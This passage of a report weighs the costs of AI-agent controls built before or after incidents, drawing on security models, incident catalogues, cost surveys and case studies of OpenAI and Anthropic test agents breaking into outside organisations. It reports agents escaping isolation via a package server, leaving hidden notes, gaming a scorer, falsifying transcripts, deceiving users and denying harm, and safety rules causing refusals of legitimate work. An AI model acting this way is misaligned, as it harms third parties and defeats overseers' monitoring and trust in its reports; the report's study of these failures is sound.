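| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At level 1, a defender that can wait suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to build defences, but it wastes less on unnecessary defences. Its return on security spending is therefore 52.8 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the other defender. At level 4, the defender with only one chance has so little idea where to spend that it builds nothing. Being able to respond later makes it worth building seven defences immediately.

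Even at the highest level of uncertainty, the defender in the model builds three controls in advance, so the model doesn't justify launching without any. Böhme and Moore also find that when defences need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should build more of them early.

They illustrate the model with British bank cards. After the banks began to require PINs in shops, fraud there fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Fraud on those purchases rose much more than the banks had forecast, and many banks then introduced card readers for online payments. Similarly, if a retailer limits the refunds its agent can give, dishonest customers might start asking for store credit.

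The result depends on each loss being small and on the defender seeing which attack succeeded. In the example, an attack costs 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, so the defender can survive many. The model suits fraud better than accidents, because a fraudster looks for the weakest check and so reveals where it is. An accident is weaker evidence of where the next one will happen, since the agent wasn't looking for a weakness.

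### When the defender learns from each attack

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a defender who only reacts can do nearly as well as one who planned with full knowledge. In the paper's model, an attacker moves through a system in steps, for example from a public web server to the database behind it. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. The attacker can see how the defender divided the budget before choosing a route. The defender learns about a step only after the attacker has used it.

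The reactive defender spends nothing until the first attack. After each attack it moves part of the budget towards the steps the attacker used, favouring those where a dollar raises his costs most. Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed plan, made by someone who knew the whole system from the start. The attacker's average extra profit per attack against the reactive defender is at most

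B × √(ln E ÷ 2T) + B × (ln E + r) ÷ T

where B is the budget, E the number of steps and T the number of attacks. The term r is the average amount by which a dollar spent on a step raises the attacker's cost. Both parts shrink towards zero as the attacks continue.

The limits shrink slowly, however. With 20 steps and r at 1, the limit is 79 per cent of the budget after ten attacks, 16 per cent after 100 and 4 per cent after 1,000. These are worst cases, and the defender may do much better. A retailer that gets false refund claims every day will soon have 1,000 attacks to learn from, but a firm with one serious incident in ten years will never have that many.

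A reactive defender can also beat a planner who lacks information. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets and only one contains anything worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which one will divide the budget equally. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the right target. The reactive defender finds that target by watching where the attacks go.

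Barth and colleagues say their result depends on no single attack being catastrophic and on the defender being able to move its budget without penalty. They accept that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophes because there is no "next round". A firm can often reassign staff without penalty, for example by moving reviewers from refunds to address changes, but it can't recover the money it spent building an isolated environment.

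The proof also measures the attacker's profit rather than the defender's loss. That makes sense for theft, because thieves may go elsewhere if it stops being profitable. But nobody profits when an agent deletes a database by mistake, so there is no attacker to deter.

The proof also does not show that real organisations react well. Kwon and Johnson's healthcare study favoured early investment. Barth and colleagues warn against overreacting to the latest attack and recommend considering all past attacks, with less weight on older ones. A firm would be overreacting if it responded to one wrong refund by having staff approve every refund.

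### Controls built from agents' failures

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that added many of its controls only after something had gone wrong. A coauthor, who is an experienced software engineer and professor, spent 12 weeks building a system that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, and he read almost none of it. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he either changed the design to prevent it or added an automatic check to catch it.

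At first he had agents audit the program's structure, including which components could interact. As the code grew, a full audit required more text than an agent can consider at once. The audits were expensive and inconsistent, and the structure deteriorated. He then described the structure in a catalogue that software could read, and gradually replaced the auditing agents with automatic checks. In another case, agents kept making plausible changes that broke rules nobody had told them about, then wasted time and tokens on repairs. He built a tool that finds the rules for the files an agent is about to change and adds them to its instructions.

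By the end, Davis and colleagues could list 41 representative controls in ten families. The most persistent failures arose between the agent that assigned work and the agents that did it, and these led to 14 overlapping controls. Tests, checks, documentation and other supporting material ran to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product's own code. The project cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for the engineer's salary. Davis and colleagues don't report the cost of the controls separately, but it can't be more than that total.

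As well as learning from failures, the engineer began with some controls, such as accessibility checks and a record of each change, which he found necessary but insufficient. He later applied what he had learned to two smaller projects. They made faster progress at the start, but new kinds of failure still appeared. This supports the claim that some controls are worth having from the beginning, and that nobody can foresee every control an agent will need.

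This is a single case with no comparison project, and the engineer helped to analyse his own work. The failures described above also wasted time and tokens rather than customers' money. The method would be much less attractive if each failure cost $300,000.

Agents that write code cheaply may weaken the case for waiting. If they cut the price of each control in the earlier example from $100,000 to $10,000, the threshold would fall from $300,000 to $30,000. A firm might as well build both controls and avoid the first loss. But cheap code helps only if the firm knows which controls to write, and Davis and colleagues argue that this judgement is now the scarce part.

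A firm can also find failures to learn from before they affect customers. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Under one rule, an agent asked to fix a bug must not change the failing test instead, unless the task calls for it. On 100 other tasks, each with a step designed to cause trouble, the rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent, and successful completions rose from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent.

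The rules' main weakness was that they made the agent refuse legitimate work. They are also instructions rather than limits outside the model, so the agent can ignore them. The failures and the test tasks came from the same collection, so the rules may work less well on other kinds of failure. The tasks in that collection were built to provoke mistakes, and a deployer could build similar tasks to test its own agent before launch.

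### First losses that cost too much

Waiting for an incident works only if the firm survives it and can then build the control. In the two-failure example, a first loss of $5 million would raise the expected cost of waiting to $2.55 million, compared with $200,000 for both controls. That loss would bankrupt a firm with $2 million in assets before it could build the missing control.

The first loss can also be larger than the cost of a single mistake, because L includes everything that goes wrong before someone finds the fault and stops it. If the refund agent starts paying the wrong customers on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday, it may have made 400 wrong payments of $200 each, which makes L $80,000 rather than $200.

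Outsiders may bear some of that loss, as they could have when laboratories' agents escaped and attacked other companies. Suppose the first failure costs the firm $200,000 and outsiders $600,000. The firm's expected cost of waiting is $150,000, so it will wait. With outsiders' losses included, the expected cost is $450,000, more than twice the price of both controls. Böhme and Moore leave outsiders' losses out of their model but acknowledge that such losses may justify public intervention.

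### Incidents that teach nothing

Both formal models assume the defender can see what happened. If the firm in the two-failure example keeps no adequate log, it may know that money is gone but not which failure was responsible. It would then have to build both controls after the loss, so waiting would cost 0.5 × (L + $200,000). A log that identified the cause would save $50,000 on average, not counting any repeated losses while staff searched for the fault. Barth and colleagues put monitoring first in their practical advice for the same reason. Dai and Wang could write their rules only because they had the agents' instructions, actions and results.

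A system that learns from incidents automatically also has to be set up before they happen. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that checks for an incident after an agent acts, has the agent repair the damage, and then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three kinds of agent, it detected over 90 per cent of incidents, and its repairs and new rules each succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

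Even when controls wait for an incident, somebody has to specify beforehand what counts as an incident and how the agent should respond. In one example, the software checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and if it has, the agent deletes the copy. Deleting the copy doesn't help if someone has already read it. Xiao and colleagues found that a language model could write these specifications almost as well as developers, so the preparation may at least be cheap.

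### Attention that fades

A firm that waits for an incident must then be willing to pay for controls, and to keep paying. Flood insurance in the United States gives some idea of how long that willingness lasts. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) examines how many people bought it before and after large floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, and a flood doesn't raise the price for those it hits. A jump in purchases after a flood therefore probably reflects a change in how people see the risk.

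The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of a flood, compared with the year before. The increase peaked at 9 per cent the following year and then shrank steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. The risk of flooding had probably changed little, since he assumes a constant chance of flooding in each community and finds no sign that one year's flood affects the next year's chance. Most communities also had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have taught residents very little.

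People responded less to floods that hit other communities. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the increase was a third as large and lasted six years. A manager who uses another firm's incident to argue for a control can likewise expect a weaker response.

Gallagher considers two explanations for the decline in insurance. Residents may forget, or people who remember may move away and newcomers may not know the history. Insurance fell faster in communities with growing populations, which supports the second explanation, but counties with more people moving in showed no clear difference. Both explanations could apply to a firm. Engineers who spent a night recovering mistaken refunds will leave, and their successors may see only a control that costs money and never seems to stop anything.

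Companies differ from homeowners, and a spending cap in software, unlike a flood policy that must be renewed, keeps working until someone removes it. Fading attention is therefore a bigger danger for controls that need money or time every year, such as human review and practice restores. The checks that Davis and colleagues describe should last better because they run automatically, although someone still has to update them. A firm in the capability trap may never have any controls to maintain, because its staff are too busy repairing damage to build them.

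### What to build before the first incident

The case for waiting is strongest for specific controls, such as a rule that detects one kind of false refund claim, and much weaker for groundwork that helps no matter what goes wrong. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to early security work that reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive. Böhme and Moore's figures suggest how much reducing uncertainty could matter. For a defender who can add defences later, going from uncertainty level 4 to level 1 cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7 to 6.1 per cent and raises the return on security spending from 35.2 to 52.8 per cent.

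For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Build before launch | Can usually wait for evidence |
|---|---|
| A log of each action and the information behind it | Alerts for particular mistakes |
| One checkpoint that every tool call passes through | Most of the individual rules at that checkpoint |
| A cap on total payments per day | Different limits for each product or type of customer |
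| Backups of the records the agent can change | Automatic repair of particular errors |
| A block on any action that could ruin the firm or seriously harm others | Checks on small, reversible actions |

The log has to come first because nobody can go back and record what the agent read last month. The cap keeps the loss from waiting affordable even if nobody predicts the failure. If the agent can pay out no more than $10,000 a day and staff would notice a fault within ten days, a refund failure can cost at most $100,000 in payments, well below the $300,000 threshold.

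The checkpoint lets the firm add a rule quickly after an incident. The refund agent saves about $46,000 a week at full volume, and the firm may have to switch it off until the new control is ready. If the checkpoint cut that shutdown from four weeks to one, it would save the firm about $138,000. With a 50 per cent chance of an incident, the expected saving is about $69,000.

The block in the last row needs to be in place before there is evidence that it's needed, because that evidence would be the loss it is meant to prevent. Like the cap, it works even if nobody has predicted how the agent will fail.

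If a firm postpones some controls until after an incident, it can decide before launch who will order them and which budget will pay for them. The engineer in the accessibility project could change any part of it as soon as he understood a failure. Davis and colleagues expect such changes to be harder in large organisations, where several teams share the authority to make them and the same failure may lead only to local repairs.

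## How often agents cause damage and what it costs

A firm can calculate what a control is worth, wait for incidents or set rules in advance. The best choice depends partly on how often agents cause damage and how much that damage costs. Calculating or waiting makes more sense when losses are frequent and moderate, and setting rules makes more sense when they are rare and very large. Two catalogues published in 2026 collect public reports of damage caused by agents.

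### What the catalogues contain

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An event counted only if an agent acted through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The searchers checked each report against the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. Of 253 incidents, they confirmed 168 as reported and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and sources contradicted the other two. In one of those two, a headline blamed an agent for deleting a television season, but the broadcaster attributed the deletion to human error.

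The researchers kept 199 incidents that they could in principle re-create and in which the agent's own choice led to the harm. Only 72 of these caused harm in real use. The rest were 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 28 incidents from companies' own tests of their models, and 10 attack campaigns. Among the 72, the most common harm was data loss (32 cases), followed by disclosure of data and breaches of containment (10 each). In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or account. In 21 it took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm.

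No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 cases, and only two involved prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker, and 76 used prompt injection.

The other catalogue gives a less clear answer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, drawn from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Many of these describe a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited, and 184 involve actual harm. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, 81 of which involve harm. Of those 81, 34 had no attacker, 44 came from attacks, and three came from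 security research. Including robots and other autonomous machines raises the share of harmful cases without an attacker to 77 of 124.

So accidents account for 86 per cent of the real harm in one catalogue and 42 per cent in the nearest equivalent part of the other. The difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues left out agents whose owners meant harm and counted attack campaigns separately, for example. Both catalogues nevertheless show that accidents are a large part of the problem, which matters for how firms test their controls. Kumar and colleagues examined a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents and found that every one depends on an attacker's instruction. A firm that measured containment only with cases like these would learn nothing about ordinary mistakes. (Their employer sells agent security products, as they disclose, though this finding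 doesn't obviously favour it.)

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared two anonymously. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to be included, and METR can't rule out far worse incidents that companies didn't notice or report.

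### Why the counts give no rate

The number of public reports depends on three things:

reports = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents reported

In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, reported incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. The catalogue can't show whether the number of incidents per run rose or fell, because only the number of reports is known. If firms ran agents five times as much and the share of incidents reported doubled, the rate per run fell by nearly 30 per cent. If use only doubled and reporting didn't change, the rate more than tripled.

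Reporting is also selective. Kumar and colleagues point out that companies with good disclosure programmes look worse because they publish more, and that hardly anyone reports a control that worked. A few prolific publishers have a large effect on the figures, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share of records with actual harm from 24 to 40 per cent. The registry also counts each event once, whether it affected one person or thousands.

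Some incidents go unreported because no one who could report them finds out. When Wang and colleagues re-created incidents with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so a firm that relied on the agent's own account would have missed most of the harm.

Even a comparison within a catalogue can mislead. In the registry, 54 per cent of the records on fully autonomous agents involve harm, compared with 8 per cent of those on assistants, but this gap mostly reflects how people found the cases. Security disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. The gap is therefore not proof that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as dangerous.

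Wang and colleagues also built 108 offline re-creations of reported incidents and ran agents based on five current models in each. The agents caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent when the researchers removed the hazard that the original report blamed. The higher rates measure how often agents cause harm when they meet a hazard that has already led another agent to do so. To get a rate for ordinary work, a firm would have to multiply them by the share of its tasks that contain such a hazard. With a 25 per cent failure rate, an agent would cause harm in one task in 4,000 if one task in 1,000 contained such a hazard, and in one task in 400,000 if one in 100,000 did.

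A firm can't easily use another firm's figure for that share either. Differences between the re-created situations explained 75 per cent of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2 per cent. So two retailers that use the same model may have very different rates of harm if one keeps its test and live databases apart and the other doesn't.

### What agents do all day

Calculating an incident rate requires counting the actions that went well, too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a starting point. It examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions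 or a requirement for approval, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way.

Humans were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a long job.

Anthropic's 0.8 per cent is a share of tool uses, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels marked about a fifth of all tools as irreversible. The share of uses can be much lower because an agent might read a hundred records for each email it sends. A deployer needs both figures, because the tools determine the largest loss an agent could cause and the uses show how often it has the chance to cause one. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, makes a similar distinction between an agent's tools, which define what it can do, and its configuration, which determines how independently it works.

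Anthropic acknowledges several limits to its figures. Claude classified the calls and often labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73 per cent figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and jobs with many steps count for more than short ones. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. It can't link separate calls into one agent's session either, so the sample can be used to count actions but not runs.

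It doesn't show how many actions went wrong either. The closest figure comes from Claude Code, where experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns. Across all users, 32 per cent of interruptions are to supply missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt for these reasons in roughly 3 per cent of turns. Most of these interruptions probably prevent wasted work rather than damage.

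Suppose a firm's agents make a million tool calls a year and 0.8 per cent of them, or 8,000, are irreversible. If one in 100 of those 8,000 is a mistake, the firm has 80 irreversible mistakes a year, but if the rate is one in 100,000, it has one about every 12 years. Anthropic's figures are compatible with both rates. At the higher rate, the firm should count its losses and use them to calculate how much to spend on controls. At the lower rate, it will learn almost nothing from its own record.

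### What the cost surveys measure

Surveys give figures for the cost of damage, but vendors sponsored all of them, and most count something other than agents' mistakes.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsored and analysed it. The sample included only organisations that had suffered a breach, 602 of them between March 2025 and February 2026, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is.

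IBM's best-known AI figure, $6 million, is also a poor estimate of what an agent's mistake costs. IBM's press release gives it as the average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI, mainly for deepfakes and malicious software. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the same amount for model inversion, an attack that recovers a model's training data. In neither case did the firm's own agent cause the loss. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that security teams use IBM's research to justify their next budget, but the $6 million figure does not measure the losses that a limit on an agent's refunds would prevent.

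EY (2025), a business services firm, surveyed 975 senior executives and found that 99 per cent of their organisations had lost money through AI-related risks. Nearly two-thirds had lost more than $1 million, and the average loss was $4.4 million. VOI's *Most Companies Experience Financial Loss Related To Risks When Applying AI* (2025) adds that all the companies had annual revenue above $1 billion, so the average loss was less than half a per cent of revenue. It lists the usual causes as compliance failures, incorrect output, biased algorithms and disruption to sustainability goals. An agent could cause some of these, but a forecasting model that takes no actions could cause them too.

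The average loss in another round of the survey was $4.9 million, and EY includes time and capital sunk into pilots in its losses. A firm that cancels a disappointing pilot has lost money on AI, but logs and spending caps would not have prevented that loss.

Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cover agents. Token Security, a security company, commissioned one of them, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). It reached 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to The Paypers. Of the respondents, 65 per cent reported an agent-related incident in the past year. Among those with an incident, 61 per cent reported exposed data, 43 per cent disruption and 35 per cent a financial loss. About 23 per cent of all respondents therefore reported a financial loss from an agent within the year.

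The second survey, commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, found that 47 per cent of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The first survey's 65 per cent has a margin of error of about five points, so the gap between the surveys needs another explanation, such as different respondents or a narrower definition of an incident. In the Zenity survey, agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 per cent of organisations, which suggests that some respondents did not count this as a security incident.

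| Survey | Who paid | What it counted | Main result | Did the firm's own agents cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | IBM | Cost of data breaches | $4.99 million on average | Not as a rule |
| EY | EY | Losses from AI-related risks | 99% had losses; $4.4 million on average | Not separated from other AI |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | Agent-related incidents | 65% had one in a year; 35% of those lost money | Agents were involved |
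| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Security incidents involving agents | 47% had one in a year | Agents were involved |

The two surveys about agents suggest that incidents are common, but they mainly report shares of firms rather than amounts of money. The amounts IBM and EY give mostly concern other risks. Multiplying a frequency from one source by an amount from another (65 per cent by $4.4 million, say, which gives $2.9 million a year) would therefore not produce a meaningful expected loss.

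The catalogues can't supply the missing cost figures. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources mention it. Reported values can differ even for a well-known case. Wang and colleagues cite news reports that value the same mistaken cryptocurrency transfer at $250,000 and $442,000.

### Two firms with the same expected loss

The size of each loss matters as much as the average annual loss because it determines what a firm can learn from experience. Suppose two firms each expect to lose $100,000 a year to their agents. One firm's agents make about 20 mistakes a year, each costing $5,000. The other firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a single $10 million loss.

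| | Frequent small losses | One rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of five years with no loss | Practically zero | 95% |
| Typical variation from year to year | $22,000 | $995,000 |
| Records needed for a rough estimate | About 10 weeks | About 400 years |

The typical variation is the standard deviation. A rough estimate here means one whose typical error is half the true average, or $50,000, so the number of years needed is

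(standard deviation ÷ $50,000)²

The first firm can soon tell whether a control works. If a $40,000 control halves its losses, the firm should see about ten mistakes in the next year instead of 20. Without the control, it would see ten or fewer by chance in only about one year in 100. The same control is worth as much on average to the second firm, but that firm will probably see no losses with or without it.

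Five years without a loss give the second firm very little evidence about its risk. The chance of such a run is 95 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and still 77 per cent if the yearly risk is 5 per cent (which would make the expected loss $500,000 a year). The firm's average loss over any five years will also be badly wrong, because it will be zero if nothing happens and at least $2 million a year, or 20 times the true figure, if the loss occurs.

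Many firms probably have both patterns at once. A retailer's agent might send a wrong refund every few weeks and also have a small chance of deleting the order database. If the two sets of invented losses belonged to one firm, its expected loss would be $200,000 a year, but its accounts would most likely show about $100,000 a year for five years. The finance director would have no reason to suspect that such a steady figure was half the true one. The firm can learn more about the large loss by checking whether its agent has permission to delete the database.

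### The data that would settle it

To measure how often agents cause damage, firms would have to report the number of actions as well as incidents. Suppose a group of firms reported 30 wrong payments out of three million that their agents made. The rate would be one in 100,000, and the uncertainty from chance alone would run only from about 0.7 to 1.4 in 100,000. Those 30 incidents, reported with the count of payments, would be better evidence of frequency than all 487 records in the registry.

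Deployers would have to supply most of this information. A developer can count the calls to its model but often can't see whether a payment was real, let alone whether it reached the right customer. The reports would also have to be compulsory, because firms with bad results have the most reason to withhold them.

News stories usually don't give enough detail to judge safety controls. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions or what the agent had read just before the harmful step. The sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't establish what happened to any control, so even a complete count of such reports wouldn't show which controls were worth buying.

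Voluntary reports of near misses can't replace compulsory ones. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's warning that reports to its long-running aviation system can't show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Such reports are useful for finding causes, but near misses that software records automatically are better for measuring frequency. If every refund passes through one checkpoint, the firm can count the refunds the checkpoint blocked and those it allowed. The count of blocked refunds would still miss any mistake the checkpoint doesn't recognise, so someone would also have to examine a random sample of the refunds that went through.

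Insurers' claims records would help most with large losses, because an insurer can pool records from many firms, knows how many clients it has and has to establish what each claim is worth. But a firm with a $250,000 deductible and 20 losses of $5,000 would never make a claim, so insurers' records would have to be combined with firms' own counts of smaller mistakes.

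## What recent incidents show about missing controls

Single cases can give some idea of whether a missing control would have limited the damage and whether the firm paid for it afterwards, which counts of incidents can't show. The useful details are which control was missing, what warnings came, what the control would have cost, what the incident exposed or destroyed, and what the firm funded next. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their own agents' attacks on other organisations that cover most of these details.

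### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in isolated environments without internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used the server to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

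About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

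The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Tried to reach the internet; began leaving notes for one another | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights on the package server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
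| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Rebuilt the server and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Answered a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

The Hugging Face breach began 46 days after agents first reached the internet and 14 days after the alert of 27 June. The leaders who dealt with the server failure on 5 July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, although one team had seen the messages in May and another had traced the June alert to them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next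 day OpenAI wrote to ask, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

OpenAI had isolated the agents, but they all shared a way out through the package server. The software most likely to detect them using it was not running on the ExploitGym tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used it on many large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest uses.

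The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In later experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards out because it wanted to measure the most the model could do, which the safeguards would have obscured. Monitoring, by contrast, can be added to a test without changing how the model performs.

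Monitoring would have cost money, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts say the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At 20 per cent, that money would have paid to monitor between $20 million and $75 million worth of computing. But OpenAI would have had to monitor every test of this kind, not only the one that went wrong.

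Stopping the test on 27 June would have cost much less. OpenAI had to interrupt its cyber tests for about two days anyway when the package server failed a week later. OpenAI could also have removed the 198 unsolved tasks, or given the agents a way to report that a task was impossible, at little expense.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including some for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. Most of the damage to access was reversible, but nobody can undo the copying of private code. Staff at both companies replaced stolen keys, and OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt the affected systems. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before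 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

### Would an earlier alert have helped?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty to flag. One agent described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to join in and wrote that the attack was unethical.

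But the claim is weaker evidence than a test would be. OpenAI used its knowledge of what the agents had done to improve the monitors in its investigation, and it doesn't say whether the monitor behind the claim also benefited from that knowledge. Outsiders didn't check the claim either. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand transcripts, but their work didn't cover the company's planned fixes, and they didn't see its report before publication.

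A day's notice would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had two weeks' notice and let the test continue, which was the default unless someone decided to stop it. The new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter as much as the new monitor. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

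The monitor also needs a record that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, usually to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders read. If so, that is a good argument for paying to keep the decision log outside the agent's environment.

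### What OpenAI funded afterwards

OpenAI did spend money on controls after the incident. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It put the riskiest work behind two separate layers of network isolation and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it didn't say how many. In an interview relayed by thezvi, Sam Altman described shifting "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

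The incident may not be the only reason OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reports. On 7 August it had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, which brought stricter requirements. Some of the methods it expanded were in development before July. Even without the breach, OpenAI would probably have increased its spending on monitoring in 2026, but perhaps later and with less urgency. It changed little after the late-May sighting and the June alert, when a small amount of money or attention could have made a large difference.

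### Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest attack dated from April, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins, according to The State of AI. Anthropic had therefore held evidence of the April attack for about three months. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

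All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. Nobody checked before each test that the environment was sealed, and no monitor in place could have stopped these runs.

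Anthropic kept logs detailed enough to reconstruct a 34-hour run action by action. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A manager who pays to store logs but not to review them can use them to explain an incident once someone knows about it, but not to limit the damage.

In the January incident, the clearest warning came from the model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work because of another configuration mistake. The model then looked for other machines, took control of one belonging to an unrelated party and read a person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A working stop command would probably have prevented the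 attack, and it's hard to think of a cheaper control.

Reading the transcripts was practical too. The first search covered about 141,000 of them in at most nine days. The second covered 481 million. Anthropic used a quick filter for signs of internet access and had Claude read only the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent) it flagged. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

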